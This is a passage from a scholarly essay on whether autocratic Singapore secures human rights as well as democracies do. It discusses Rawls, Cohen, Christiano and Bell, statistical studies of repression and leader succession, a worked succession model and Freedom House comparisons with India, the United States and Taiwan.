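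Britain's parliament could do the same with a bare majority, so legal rules alone do not explain why a right is more secure in one country than another. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In December 2004 its highest court declared the law incompatible with human rights. Ministers could lawfully have ignored the declaration, but they faced an organised opposition, criticism from part of the press and an election within months. In March 2005 they replaced the power with "control orders", some of which came close to house arrest. By then some of the men had spent three years in prison. The judgment stood, though the protection that elections and courts together gave the men was late and incomplete.

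The security of a right is therefore a matter of degree, and it differs between rights within the same country. A rough way to estimate it is to list the people whose agreement would be enough to end the protection, and count how many of them depend on the ruler for their posts. By this test, commercial rights in Singapore are fairly secure, because investors could leave and their departure would hurt the whole government. Detainees under the Internal Security Act have few protectors with such leverage.

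### Rawls's decent societies

John Rawls, the leading liberal philosopher of the twentieth century, approached the matter from foreign policy. Rawls (1999), in *The Law of Peoples*, tried to work out which undemocratic societies a liberal democracy should accept as equals. He distinguished five types of society:

- liberal peoples, which are constitutional democracies;
- decent peoples, which are not liberal but give their members a substantial role in political decisions;
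- outlaw states, which are aggressive or violate human rights;
- burdened societies, whose history or poverty makes decent government very hard to achieve;
- benevolent absolutisms, which honour human rights but deny their members a meaningful political role.

Rawls's list of human rights is short. It contains life, including subsistence and security; freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation; enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought; personal property; and formal equality, meaning that the law treats similar cases alike. In a footnote he added that Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights may all count as human rights proper, pending some questions of interpretation. That range includes Article 9, which forbids arbitrary arrest and detention, but not Articles 19 to 21, which cover free expression, assembly and the vote. Rawls therefore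 required more of governments than Kausikan did in 1996, when he proposed a core of rights that left out the general right to liberty.

A decent society must have no aggressive aims, and its legal system must secure human rights, impose genuine moral duties on everyone in the territory, and follow an idea of the common good. Officials must sincerely and reasonably believe that the law does this and be willing to defend it publicly in the courts.

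Rawls described one way to organise such a society, which he called a decent consultation hierarchy. People take part as members of groups, not as individual voters:

1. Every person belongs to a group, and a body that includes some of the group's own members represents it.
2. The rulers consult all these bodies before they decide.
3. They weigh each body's claims and decide according to the country's declared priorities, on fair and explicit terms of cooperation.
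4. Officials explain the decision to those who object.
5. Objectors who are not satisfied may protest again, and the government owes them a fuller reply.

Officials may not dismiss objectors as too incompetent to understand. A government that did so, Rawls wrote, would be a "paternalistic regime".

Rawls's example is an invented Muslim country, Kazanistan. Only Muslims may hold its highest offices, but people of other faiths practise without fear and can rise to senior military command. Dissent there has led to major reforms in women's rights, after judges agreed that the old rules did not fit the society's own idea of justice. Kazanistan has no competitive elections. Rawls did not think it perfectly just, but he thought liberal peoples should accept it as a member in good standing of international society and should not press it to become liberal.

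The people of Rawls's imaginary Kazanistan have more than good treatment, because they can demand reasons and the government must answer. It is less clear who would make the government answer if it refused. Rawls wrote that a decent government is viable "provided that its rulers do not allow themselves to be corrupted". That condition assumes away the threat Shue wanted a guarantee against. Some writers think only liberal democracy prevents violations of human rights, and Rawls allowed that they might be right. He claimed that one can coherently imagine a decent hierarchical society, and that it would deserve toleration if it existed. He accepted that if history showed such regimes to be nearly always oppressive, "the case for liberal democracy is made".

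Rawls wrote much less about benevolent absolutisms, although they are the closest match in his scheme to a rights-respecting autocracy. In one place he says they "honor human rights", and in another that they honour "most" of them. The difference matters because a state that honours only most human rights could still torture. Huseby explains that benevolent absolutisms stay outside the Society of Peoples because they are not well-ordered. They may defend themselves against attack if they keep the peace and respect other peoples, but they have no part in agreeing the rules. Thomas Pogge objected in *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice* that this denies them equal respect. However, Rawls excludes them because their subjects have no standing to object when the good treatment stops, and that standing is what separates a right, in Shue's sense, from good treatment.

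### Where Singapore would fall

A liberal people gives its members equal political liberties. Singapore falls short of this because its newspaper licensing and election rules favour the governing party. It still resembles a liberal people in some ways, since it gives every adult citizen a vote and, unlike Kazanistan, allows people of any religion to become prime minister.

Singapore meets some of Rawls's criteria for a decent hierarchical people. It is peaceful, and its Shared Values state an idea of the common good. Some of its institutions also treat people as members of groups, since many parliamentary teams must include a candidate from an ethnic minority, but Singaporeans mostly vote as individuals. Its treatment of dissent is a larger difficulty. Rawls let a decent society require that protest stay within its basic idea of justice, and a minister could cite the Shared Values as that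 idea. But Rawls also wanted officials to justify the law in court, and Singapore's ministers have not had to justify a security detention there since 1989. Goh Chok Tong's idea of government as trusteeship is close to the paternalism that Rawls ruled out, although Goh's ministers did answer questions in parliament.

"Benevolent absolutism" fits Singapore badly because Singaporeans have a meaningful, though limited, role in decisions. In 2011 voters in one constituency unseated the foreign minister, George Yeo, and the PAP's national share fell to 60 per cent. The government then cut ministers' pay by about a third, which an absolute ruler would have had less reason to do.

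A severe critic might call Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore an outlaw state. Rawls applied the term even to peaceful governments if their policy was to violate the human rights of certain minorities, and Chia Thye Poh's 22 years in prison without trial are hard to reconcile with Article 9. But Rawls clearly had worse governments in mind, and he reserved intervention for grave cases. Present-day Singapore fits best among decent peoples without a consultation hierarchy, a category Rawls mentioned but left empty. Whether it qualifies depends on whether its detention laws and executions violate Rawls's short list of human rights, and he gave little guidance on that.

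### Whether democracy is itself a human right

Rawls left a space between what justice requires and what human rights require. Cohen, in *Is there a Human Right to Democracy?*, published in 2006, places democracy in that space. Joshua Cohen, an American political philosopher, thinks that justice requires democracy in every country, including Singapore. He nonetheless denies that it is a human right:

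1. Human rights are urgent standards to which outsiders may hold every political society.
2. Their justification must be one that people from different religious and moral traditions can reasonably accept.
3. The best such justification is membership: a society must give due weight to the good of each person under its rule.
4. Democracy rests on a more demanding idea, that all members are political equals.
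5. A society could treat everyone as a member without treating everyone as a political equal.
6. So a society could honour human rights without being a democracy, though it would still be unjust.

Step 5 depends on what Cohen calls collective self-determination, which has three conditions. The political process must represent the people's diverse interests and be accountable for its decisions. Everyone must have a right to dissent from those decisions and appeal against them. The government must normally explain its decisions publicly by reference to the common good of the whole society. Where these conditions hold, Cohen thinks outsiders should respect the result, partly because the society's members may have a real obligation to obey its laws, and outsiders should not use force to change arrangements that members are obliged to follow.

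Cohen answers the charge that his view is patronising. He holds that justice requires democracy in every society, though human rights do not, so he is not setting one standard for Westerners and another for everyone else. He also argues that even if democracy is the true standard, its truth is not enough to justify including it in a code that all societies must share, since religious believers could also claim truth for their doctrines.

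Cohen's argument supports the PAP less than its conclusion suggests. His examples of what toleration does not cover include imprisonment without trial and persecution for religious or political convictions. He also thinks the case for deferring to an undemocratic society is weaker where democratic ideas have deep roots in the political culture, as Chong's findings suggest they do in Singapore. But he stresses that deference is more appropriate where a government provides health, education and economic security for everyone, and Singapore does better on that count.

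Thomas Christiano, another American philosopher, reached the opposite conclusion from premises that a sceptic about equality could accept. In *An Instrumental Argument for a Human Right to Democracy*, Christiano (2011) argues that democracies are "normally reliable protectors" of certain urgent rights, including those against torture, arbitrary killing and arbitrary detention, and that other regimes reliably fail to protect them. He concludes that everyone has a right to democracy, because everyone has these urgent rights and democracy is by far the most reliable way to protect them. His evidence comes from statistical comparisons of many countries. He argues that democracies protect these rights better because people who oppose the authorities can speak and organise against abuses.

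Hallal's *Some Problems with an Instrumental Argument for a Human Right to Democracy* considers three readings of Christiano's main premise. The first, that democracy is enough to protect these rights, is false, since the UN Human Rights Committee once found that even the Netherlands had detained a lawyer arbitrarily. The second is that democracy is necessary to protect them. Hallal thinks Singapore and Oman refute this, because both scored well on a standard scale of state violence. The third, which is all Christiano claimed, is that democracies protect these rights better than the alternatives do. Hallal objects that some kinds of democracy also protect rights better than others, so the same reasoning would give everyone a right to the best-performing constitution and leave peoples nothing to decide.

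That last objection is weak. Evidence about a broad type of government can support a right to a government of that type, just as evidence that seat belts save lives supports a duty to fit them without showing which make is best. Hallal's use of Singapore is a more serious objection. Christiano and Shue can say that Singaporeans have protection but not secure rights, because their rulers could withdraw it. Hallal replies that a state that could violate rights has not necessarily done so. Both claims are true, because Hallal's is about Singapore's record on rights and the other is about how secure those rights are.

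Cohen had anticipated the instrumental argument, pointing out that regimes that cause famine and tyranny usually lack more than elections. During the Great Leap Forward, China had no rule of law, no free press and no right of dissent, so it is hard to blame its famine on the absence of democracy in particular. A society with all three but no competitive elections might protect people well. Christiano's argument depends on such societies being rare or short-lived.

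Hong Kong is the best real test of that. For decades under British rule it had independent courts and a lively press, though its people never chose their government in a competitive election. The courts and press largely survived the return to China in 1997. In June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on which Hong Kong's people had no vote. Within about a year the authorities had arrested many leading opposition figures and the newspaper *Apple Daily* had closed. The case supports Cohen because rights were well protected for a long time without local democracy. It supports Christiano because Beijing could end that protection without a local vote, and because the earlier rulers answered to voters, though those voters lived in Britain.

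Christiano and Cohen also disagree about self-determination. Peter (2015), in *A Human Right to Democracy?*, notes that many critics of a human right to democracy rely on the freedom of peoples to choose their own constitution. Christiano denies that this freedom conflicts with the right. The natural ground for his denial is that a constitution chosen by a few people is not the people's choice. Cohen tries to explain, with his three conditions, how a people could decide collectively without equal votes, but a ruler's word that the conditions have been met would not be enough, because somebody has to be free to dispute it.

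### Rule by merit and the problem of removal

Cohen, Rawls and Christiano treat government without elections as something to tolerate or replace. Two philosophers who draw on Confucian thought have made a more positive case for it. Joseph Chan, a political theorist from Hong Kong, laid out the moral basis for that case in *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014). He holds that political authority exists to serve the people. In his view nobody has a natural right to rule, not even voters, because a vote is a share of power over others. Institutions deserve support if they promote the well-being of the governed and the governed willingly accept them.

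Daniel Bell, a Canadian who has long taught in Asia, argued against choosing national leaders by election in *The China Model* (2015). He held that governing a large country takes intelligence, social skill and a willingness to put the public first. Elections test these qualities poorly, in his view, because most voters know little about policy and candidates spend their time campaigning. Elected leaders also answer only to voters, so they have weak reasons to protect future generations or foreigners. Bell proposed that a state could instead select officials by examination, try them out in towns and provinces, and promote those who perform well. He would keep elections at the local level, where voters know the candidates and mistakes do less harm, and allow experiments at the levels between local and national government. He saw this system as an ideal that China had partly moved towards,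 but admitted that its practice fell well short.

The strongest version of the combined argument does not rely on Asian exceptionalism or excuse cruelty. In *East Meets West* (2000), Bell treated the bans on murder, torture, slavery and genocide as common ground between East Asian and Western thinkers. If power over people must be justified by their interests, and choosing rulers by merit served those interests better than voting, they would seem to have no complaint except that they lacked an equal say.

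The obvious weakness of a meritocracy is in removing leaders who fail. Examinations control entry and superiors decide on promotion, but the people at the top have no superiors. Their colleagues could dismiss them, but many owe them their careers. Officials may also disagree about whether a policy has failed, and a leader who believes himself the ablest person available will think his critics are mistaken. An election settles the matter without agreement on the leader's merits, because a government that loses must leave office whether the voters had good reasons, bad reasons or none.

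Bell replied that a meritocracy can limit the damage by other means. Collective leadership stops one person from acting as Mao did, and age and term limits remove leaders without anyone having to prove that they have failed. He also wanted stronger independent checks on corruption and more freedom to criticise. To answer the charge that the people never consented, he suggested that China could hold a referendum on the whole system.

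China's legislature abolished the term limit on the presidency in March 2018 by 2,958 votes to 2, and Xi Jinping began a third term in 2023. Bell can fairly say that a bad practice does not refute an ideal, just as a rigged election does not refute democracy. But this failure followed from the arrangement itself, because the limit bound the ruler only while the people he had promoted were willing to enforce it. A referendum would not have solved this. A fair one would need a free press and people at liberty to campaign for a "no", and if the government held such votes regularly, with power at stake each time, they would effectively be competitive elections.

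Singapore combines selection by merit with elections to address the problem. The PAP chooses candidates through interviews and trials in office, then puts them before voters, who have voted out a minister, George Yeo, but never a government.

Chan's proposal is more democratic than his theory of authority requires. He would pair an elected chamber with a second chamber of experienced public servants, chosen for their character by people who have worked with them. His account of rights helps explain why. He observes that nobody in a good family needs to invoke rights, and a good ruler's subjects might not need to either. Rights are a fallback for when virtue fails. They therefore cannot depend on the ruler's good will, because they have to work against a ruler who is no longer virtuous.

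## Statistical studies of rights and succession in autocracies, since 2000

Political scientists have compared repression across most of the world's countries, mainly by looking at physical integrity rights. Economists have studied how growth changes when a leader dies. Neither group directly measured what happens to rights after a succession in an autocracy, so any estimate of how often bad rulers follow good ones, and how much worse people fare under them, has to combine their results.

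### Where on the scale of democracy rights improve

Most of the studies of rights use two datasets. Polity rates how democratic each country is, from −10 to 10. The Political Terror Scale rates abuse from 1 to 5, using the yearly country reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. At level 1, nobody goes to prison for their views and torture is rare. At level 3, political imprisonment is extensive, and at level 5, terror reaches the whole population. Singapore in the 1980s is hard to place on this scale. It held few political prisoners, which fits level 2, but level 3 includes unlimited detention for political views, as happened to Chia Thye Poh.

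Early researchers mostly assumed that each step towards democracy reduced abuse by the same amount. Davenport and Armstrong (2004), in *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights*, tested that assumption on data from 1976 to 1996. One of their methods, LOESS, fits a curve to neighbouring data points instead of a straight line to all of them. Another estimates a separate effect for each level of democracy. With both methods, more democracy brought no reduction in abuse below a threshold of about 8 on the Polity scale, but above it abuse fell roughly in a straight line.

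Polity gave Singapore a score of −2 in those years, so the results give no reason to expect that a slightly more competitive Singapore would have treated its detainees better. They also weaken the usual case for democracy, because countries that scored 6 or 7 counted as democracies but had, on average, no better record on these rights than autocracies. If state D in the comparison argument is such a democracy, an unexceptional autocracy could have a better record.

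A year later Bueno de Mesquita, Downs and colleagues, in *Thinking Inside the Box*, asked which features of democracy reduce human rights abuse. They split the Polity score into five components, among them competition between parties and limits on the executive. They compared each country's components in one year with its terror score five years later, using data from 1976 to 2001 and controlling for war, population and earlier abuse. Neither the overall Polity score nor the usual cut-off for democracy, a score of 6, had a significant effect. Abuse was much lower only at the top level of the components, especially party competition. The average terror score was between 2.98 and 3.15 at the four lowest of six levels of competition, 2.76 at the fifth and 1.58 at the sixth.

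Their explanation is that a government gains little by crushing a rival who may soon be in power. This cannot explain why Singapore has so few political killings, because the PAP has had no rival close to power since the 1960s.

Elections alone did not help. Countries that elected their leaders but restricted parties, or left the executive without firm limits, tended to have worse records. Average abuse was 2.77 where the executive was fully constrained but party competition was incomplete, compared with 1.51 where the executive was fully constrained and parties competed fully. These figures are only weak evidence against Cohen's idea that an autocracy with strong courts and a right of dissent could protect people without competitive elections, because the group averaging 2.77 includes elected governments such as India's.

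Davenport's *The Promise of Democratic Pacification* studied 137 countries from 1976 to 1996 and found that democracy generally reduced both state killing and political restrictions, while democratisation tended to increase both. He distinguished states that democracy "pacifies" from states that it merely "tames", where the government kills less but keeps restricting its opponents. Singapore resembles a tamed state, although it reached that condition without becoming a democracy.

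Even rich, long-standing democracies differ in how well they protect rights. Joshi, Maloy and Peterson argue that those with more inclusive institutions should do better, even when they face armed conflict. A defender of democracy can therefore criticise D as too undemocratic, but must then admit that elections are not enough to make a state protect rights well.

### How reliable the scores are

Hill and Jones (2014), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Explanations for State Repression*, used data from 1981 to 1999 to test how well the causes proposed by earlier scholars predict repression. They used cross-validation, which means fitting a model to part of the data and testing how well it predicts the rest, because a factor can have a statistically significant link with repression and still be of little use for predicting it. Few of the proposed causes improved the predictions much. Some features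 of domestic legal systems, such as independent courts, did well, as did some economic and demographic factors.

Democracy predicted some kinds of repression much better than others. Hill and Jones attributed this to overlap between the measures of democracy and repression. In Polity, for example, two of the lower levels of party competition are called "repression" and "suppression". A government that jails the opposition can therefore receive a lower democracy score and a worse rights score for the same act. This overlap probably accounts for part of the gap that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found. It is a less convincing explanation for differences in torture or killing, which are not part of the definition of democracy.

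The result on legal systems only partly supports Singapore's defenders, because the country's courts are strong in commercial cases but cannot review the grounds for a security detention.

The scores also depend on reports whose standards have changed. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, sought to explain why average scores had barely moved in 35 years although many more countries held elections. He argued that monitors had come to look harder for abuse, look in more places and classify more acts as abuse. In Guatemala, state agents often made opponents disappear in the 1960s and early 1970s, but Amnesty International did not document the practice until 1976. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said that it might now classify as torture some acts it had once called inhuman and degrading treatment.

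To test this, Fariss combined the report-based scores with records of genocides and other mass killings, covering 9,267 country-years from 1949 to 2010. Researchers revise the records of killings as new evidence appears, so they can serve as a consistent baseline. He then compared a model in which the monitors' standard stayed constant with one that let it change from year to year. The second model fitted the data better. In that model, respect for physical integrity rights declined until the late 1970s and then improved.

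Some scholars still doubt that practices have improved much. But a later experiment with the Political Terror Scale's coders found no sign that they had become harsher, which suggests that any drift in the scores comes from the reports they score.

One state's score from 1985 and another's from 2020 may therefore reflect different standards. Fariss found no drift in how monitors judged political imprisonment, which Amnesty had concentrated on from the start, so comparisons over long periods are safer for Singapore's detentions than for torture. Differences between countries in the same year can also mislead, since monitors find more abuse where they can visit prisons and talk to victims. An open country may look worse than a closed one that treats its prisoners the same way.

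The newest data give less support to a sharp division between democracies and autocracies. University of Rhode Island's *New research challenges a common assumption* (2026) introduced a database covering 40 years of government-linked abuses, which records atrocities under both kinds of regime. In The African Mirror's *Atrocities take place in democratic nations as well as autocratic ones*, the database's creators rate the United States as a medium-level case as of 2025, largely because of extrajudicial killings. They count both American police shootings and Iran's killing of protesters as atrocities, but rank them by severity. If counts of killings are not adjusted for population, a country of about 340 million people will look worse than one of 6 million even if each person faces the same risk.

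### What happens when leaders change

The studies of repression compare institutions, but in an autocracy much may depend on who is in charge. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied growth before and after the deaths of 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. They chose these deaths because a failing economy can cause other changes of leader. Growth changed after the deaths by more than chance would explain. The effect was strongest in autocracies, especially where the ruler faced few constraints, and they found no clear effect in democracies. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth.

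Some of these deaths led to faster growth and others to slower growth. The study therefore shows that a country's fortunes depend more on the individual leader when that leader is an autocrat, but not that autocrats are better or worse than elected leaders on average.

Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu (2007), in *Making Autocracy Work*, tried to explain why some autocracies nonetheless do well for decades. Every autocrat needs the support of some group, such as senior officers or party leaders, which the authors call the selectorate. Their argument runs as follows:

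1. The selectorate can remove a leader who performs badly.
2. Its members will do so only if they expect to keep their own positions under the next leader.
3. Where their positions depend on one particular leader, they put up with his failures.
4. So autocracies govern well when the selectorate is secure and the leader is not.

Besley and Kudamatsu found that successful autocracies changed leaders more often than unsuccessful ones. When leaders of successful autocracies died naturally, the selectorate tended to keep power. Both findings fit the theory, although success might itself make a selectorate more secure.

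Even where leaders matter, it is hard to know which of them deserve credit. William Easterly and Steven Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, adapted a method that researchers use to judge schoolteachers by their pupils' results. Growth under a leader reflects his own contribution, the country's other circumstances and luck. The method therefore gives him only part of the difference between the growth he presided over and the growth one would otherwise expect. In its simplest form:

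credit = difference in growth × V ÷ (V + N/T)

Here V is the variance in leaders' true contributions, N is the variance in luck from year to year, and T is the leader's years in office. As an invented example, suppose V is 1 and N is 25. A leader whose country grew 4 points faster than expected for 10 years then gets credit for about 1.1 of those points. A leader with the same growth record over 31 years, the length of Lee Kuan Yew's time in office, would get credit for about 2.2.

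Easterly and Pennings concluded that average growth under a leader is a poor guide to that leader's contribution, and that many leaders usually credited with growth do not stand out. This is compatible with Jones and Olken's result, because one can show that leaders matter as a group without identifying the good ones. In Singapore, growth stayed high for most of the 1990s after Lee stepped down. That is a reason to give Lee less personal credit, but also to expect that the country's success does not depend on one person.

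*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu and colleagues, re-examined the question behind the Lee hypothesis using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often democratise after a slump, so the researchers controlled for changes in income in the preceding years. As a separate check, they used waves of democratisation among a country's neighbours, which are less likely to result from its own economic troubles. They estimated that democratisation made income per head about 20 per cent higher after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. If this estimate is right, democracy does more for growth than Sen claimed, and the Lee hypothesis is false on average.

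It could still be true of Singapore. A gain of 20 per cent over 25 years is less than one percentage point a year, whereas Jones and Olken's estimate for a good leader is about 1.5 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the methods differ, but it shows how democracy could be better for growth in general while a few well-led autocracies outgrow nearly every democracy.

All four studies are mainly about the economy. Applying their findings to rights means assuming that a ruler with enough power to transform or ruin an economy can also do more to protect people or abuse them. This is plausible, and Aurangzeb's reign is one example, but the studies did not test it.

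### Why Singapore is the standard example

Lee was one of many rulers who promised development in return for obedience. Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law in the Philippines in 1972 and promised a disciplined "New Society". His government jailed and tortured thousands of people. The economy grew for some years with the help of foreign loans, then shrank by about 7 per cent in both 1984 and 1985.

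Côte d'Ivoire under Félix Houphouët-Boigny is closer to Singapore. Its economy grew fast for almost two decades after independence in 1960, and foreign admirers called it a miracle. In 1978, someone looking for a model autocracy could reasonably have chosen Côte d'Ivoire. Falling cocoa prices and debt ended the boom around 1980. Houphouët-Boigny died in office in 1993, soldiers overthrew his successor in 1999, and civil war broke out in 2002.

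People cite Singapore now because they know how it turned out, which statisticians call selection on the outcome. Someone who examines only Singapore may conclude that giving up political rights is worthwhile, just as someone who examines only lottery winners will conclude that buying tickets is a good investment. A fairer test would start with all the autocracies that made Lee's promise around 1960 and count how many kept it.

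The comparison argument compares an autocracy chosen from among the best with a democracy chosen for its poor record. Extreme results are usually due in part to luck or measurement error, so one should expect the gap between S and D to narrow, other things being equal.

None of this makes Singapore's past record worse, so it does not refute step 2 of the argument. Selection matters when someone cites Singapore to recommend autocracy to other countries or to predict how a future Singaporean government will behave.

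### A succession example with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much such a prediction depends on succession. A democracy has a constant rights score of 65 out of 100. An autocracy scores 80 under a good ruler and 30 under a bad one, and its present ruler is good. At each succession, the new ruler has a 0.7 probability, called the persistence, of being the same type as the old one.

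After one succession the ruler is good with probability 0.7, so the expected score is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65. The autocracy has lost its whole lead. After two successions the ruler is good if the type persisted twice or changed twice, which has a probability of 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The expected score is then 59. In general, with persistence p, the expected score after n successions is:

55 + 25 × (2p − 1)ⁿ

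When p is between 0.5 and 1, the second term shrinks with each succession, and the score approaches 55. Higher persistence delays the fall:

| Persistence | After 1 succession | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 65 | 59 | 57 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 64 | 60 | 57 |
| 0.9 | 75 | 71 | 68 | 63 |
| 0.95 | 78 | 75 | 73 | 70 |

The autocracy needs a persistence of at least about 0.82 to stay ahead of the democracy after two successions, and about 0.87 after three. At 0.9 it stays ahead through four successions, which could take 80 years if each ruler serves for 20. Few people look further ahead than that when they make political choices, so a defender of the autocracy does not need to show that good rule will last for ever.

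Averaging over the whole period also favors the autocracy, because its best years come first. Even at a persistence of 0.7, the average score across the present ruler and the next three is just above 65 if all four serve equally long.

After one succession at 0.7, both states have an expected score of 65, but the autocracy is riskier because its people face a 30 per cent chance of living under a ruler who scores 30. Someone who mainly wants to avoid torture or indefinite detention would have good reason to choose the democracy, whose score does not depend on who governs.

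The long-run figure of 55 comes from assuming that bad rule is as likely to persist as good rule. If instead a good ruler had a good successor with probability 0.9, but a bad ruler had a bad successor with probability only 0.5, the autocracy would have a good ruler about 83 per cent of the time. Its long-run average score would be about 72, permanently above the democracy's. With these scores, the autocracy does better in the long run if a change from bad to good is more than 7/3 times as likely as a change from good to bad. Besley and Kudamatsu's secure selectorate could produce this pattern, because it can remove a bad ruler without losing power itself. If a bad ruler can fill the selectorate with his supporters, the pattern reverses.

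Assuming that the democracy's score stays constant is generous to the democracy. Nord and colleagues estimate that democracy in the United States has fallen back to its 1965 level, and they report that the quality of elections was declining in 22 countries in 2025, up from 11 in 2005. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that abuse rose sharply when full party competition weakened, so such a decline may well harm physical integrity rights. If the democracy's average score fell from 65 to 55, its long-run advantage in the original example would disappear.

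### Singapore's handovers of 1990, 2004 and 2024

Goh Chok Tong succeeded Lee Kuan Yew in November 1990, Lee Hsien Loong succeeded Goh in August 2004, and Lawrence Wong succeeded Lee Hsien Loong in May 2024. None of these successions involved a purge or a coup, and the main policies continued each time. Do these three successions justify a persistence above 0.7?

Suppose first that all three count as cases of a good ruler with a good successor. Three such cases in a row would happen about 34 per cent of the time if the true persistence were 0.7, and about 73 per cent of the time if it were 0.9. The record is therefore only about twice as likely at 0.9 as at 0.7. Laplace's standard rule for small samples, which adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, gives an estimate of 4/5, or 0.8. With that persistence, the autocracy in the example is still ahead of the democracy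 after one succession and about level with it after two.

Selection weakens even this evidence. If 60 autocracies had started with good rulers, and each good ruler had a 0.7 chance of being followed by another, about 20 would have had three good successors in a row by chance. Someone writing about one of those 20 could easily credit its unbroken record to a reliable system rather than luck.

The three handovers were also not independent tests. Lee Kuan Yew stayed in the cabinet until 2011, through all of Goh's time as prime minister and the first years of his son Lee Hsien Loong's. Goh remained as senior minister after 2004, and Lee Hsien Loong took the same post in 2024. A new prime minister who wanted to change course would have had to do so with his predecessor still in the cabinet. This arrangement may itself help good rule persist, but Singapore has not yet had a handover without it.

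The way the PAP chooses its leaders is better evidence than the number of handovers. In the 1980s the younger ministers picked Goh as their leader, although Lee Kuan Yew later said his own first choice had been Tony Tan. Heng Swee Keat, whom the party had chosen to succeed Lee Hsien Loong, stepped aside in 2021. A former minister then consulted 19 senior figures one by one, and 15 of them preferred Wong. The party's leaders can keep their positions while the prime minister changes, which is what Besley and Kudamatsu's theory requires. Voters add some pressure, as the PAP's losses in 2011 showed. These are good reasons to think that a competent prime minister of Singapore will probably have a competent successor.

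It is less clear that the same process selects for respect for rights. Ministers have strong reasons to remove a leader who damages the economy or loses votes, but much weaker reasons to remove one who detains a few unpopular activists. Dhanabalan, a minister who had been uneasy about the arrests of 1987, later left the cabinet, while Lee stayed until he chose to step down.

An orderly succession can bring a worse ruler. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz (2016) studied 79 autocrats who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. Regimes survive much more often than good rule does. Mexico's governing party changed presidents on schedule every six years from 1934 to 2000, but under one of them, Gustavo Díaz Ordaz, soldiers shot protesting students in 1968. China's Communist Party managed orderly handovers in 2002 and 2012. The second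 brought in Xi Jinping, whose government arrested human rights lawyers in 2015 and began mass detentions of Uyghurs in Xinjiang around 2017.

Singapore has smaller extremes than China, and its ministers face elections, so a persistence above 0.7 is a reasonable guess for competent government. Three handovers among close colleagues provide much less support for assuming the same persistence in the treatment of dissidents. The evidence would be stronger if the PAP had removed a serving prime minister for abusing his powers, or if officials had refused to obey one who tried to abuse them. Neither has happened, perhaps because no prime minister has given the party or officials reason to act.

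## Singapore's rights record compared with three democracies, 2015–2026

Whether Singapore has a better rights record than a democracy depends on the democracy and the rights being compared. The United States is a rich democracy whose scores have been falling for two decades. India is the most populous democracy, though scholars dispute whether it still is one. Taiwan has a mostly Chinese population, like Singapore, and was under one-party rule until the late 1980s.

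### Freedom House's scores

Freedom House scores each country from 0 to 4 on 15 questions about civil liberties. Seven cover expression, belief and association, and the other eight cover the rule of law and personal autonomy. The table totals the points from its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), which assesses events in 2025.

| | Singapore | India | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
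| Expression, belief and association (of 28) | 10 | 15 | 24 | 27 |
| Rule of law and personal autonomy (of 32) | 19 | 16 | 25 | 28 |
| All civil liberties (of 60) | 29 | 31 | 49 | 55 |
| Political rights (of 40) | 19 | 31 | 32 | 38 |

Singapore does not score higher than the United States on any of these 15 civil liberties questions, so no choice of weights can put it ahead. It ties on three: equal treatment, social freedoms such as the choice of a marriage partner, and freedom from economic exploitation. Taiwan also equals or beats Singapore on every question. According to Freedom House's *Taiwan* (2026), Taiwan lost a point for its judiciary because politicians could not agree on appointments and the Constitutional Court lacked a quorum for most of the year.

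Singapore scores higher than the United States on one of Freedom House's ten political rights questions, the one about safeguards against corruption. Freedom House lowered the American score on that question from 3 to 2, partly because of conflicts of interest involving the businesses of President Trump's family. His administration had also cut the Justice Department's unit for political corruption from 36 career lawyers to two.

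Singapore's and India's scores are much closer. Singapore leads by one point each on religious freedom, due process, property, social freedoms and freedom from economic exploitation. India leads by one point each on the media, academic freedom, assembly, non-governmental organisations and judicial independence, and by two on trade unions. Without the question on trade unions, the two countries would tie at 28.

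The order also depends on how much each group of rights counts. As a percentage of the maximum, Singapore scores 35.7 on expression, belief and association and 59.4 on the rule of law and autonomy. India scores 53.6 and 50. If the first group has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the overall scores are:

- Singapore: 35.7w + 59.4(1 − w)
- India: 53.6w + 50(1 − w)

India and Singapore score equally when w, the weight on the first group, is about 0.34, and Singapore scores higher when w is lower. Freedom House's questions imply a weight of 28/60, or 0.47, which puts India ahead.

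In March 2025 officials in the Indian city of Nagpur demolished the homes of several Muslims they accused of rioting, although the Supreme Court had ruled such demolitions unconstitutional the year before. A family in that position may reasonably care more about its house than about whether newspapers need a licence. But a High Court order stopped the demolitions, and India's judges are more willing than Singapore's to obstruct the government, so the family also has some reason to value the areas in which India does better than Singapore.

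India's figures leave out Indian Kashmir, which Freedom House assesses separately, though Kashmir still belongs in India's rights record. It has only about 1 per cent of India's population, so including it would hardly change an average, but it matters a great deal to anyone who judges a state by how it treats the people it treats worst.

Singapore's total Freedom House score has stayed near 50 out of 100 since 2015. India's has dropped from the high 70s to 62. The American score, now 81, has fallen by 12 points in two decades and is its lowest since Freedom House began publishing scores on this scale in 2002. The gap between Singapore and these two countries has narrowed because their scores fell. Taiwan's score rose to 93 over the same years.

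### Violence, policing and prisons

Singapore protects physical integrity rights better than the United States and India do, as measured by the Political Terror Scale. In recent years, coders have generally rated Singapore and Taiwan 1 or 2 on the scale, where 1 is best, the United States about 3, and India 3 or 4.

Freedom House gives Singapore 2 points out of 4 for protection from illegitimate force and from war, the same as India and one fewer than the United States. The equal scores are hard to accept as a measure of how much violence people face, since Freedom House itself reports torture and rape by Indian police and extrajudicial killings by Indian soldiers fighting insurgents. Singapore probably loses points for caning and hanging convicted criminals. The scale has only five possible scores, so countries with different levels of violence can receive the same one.

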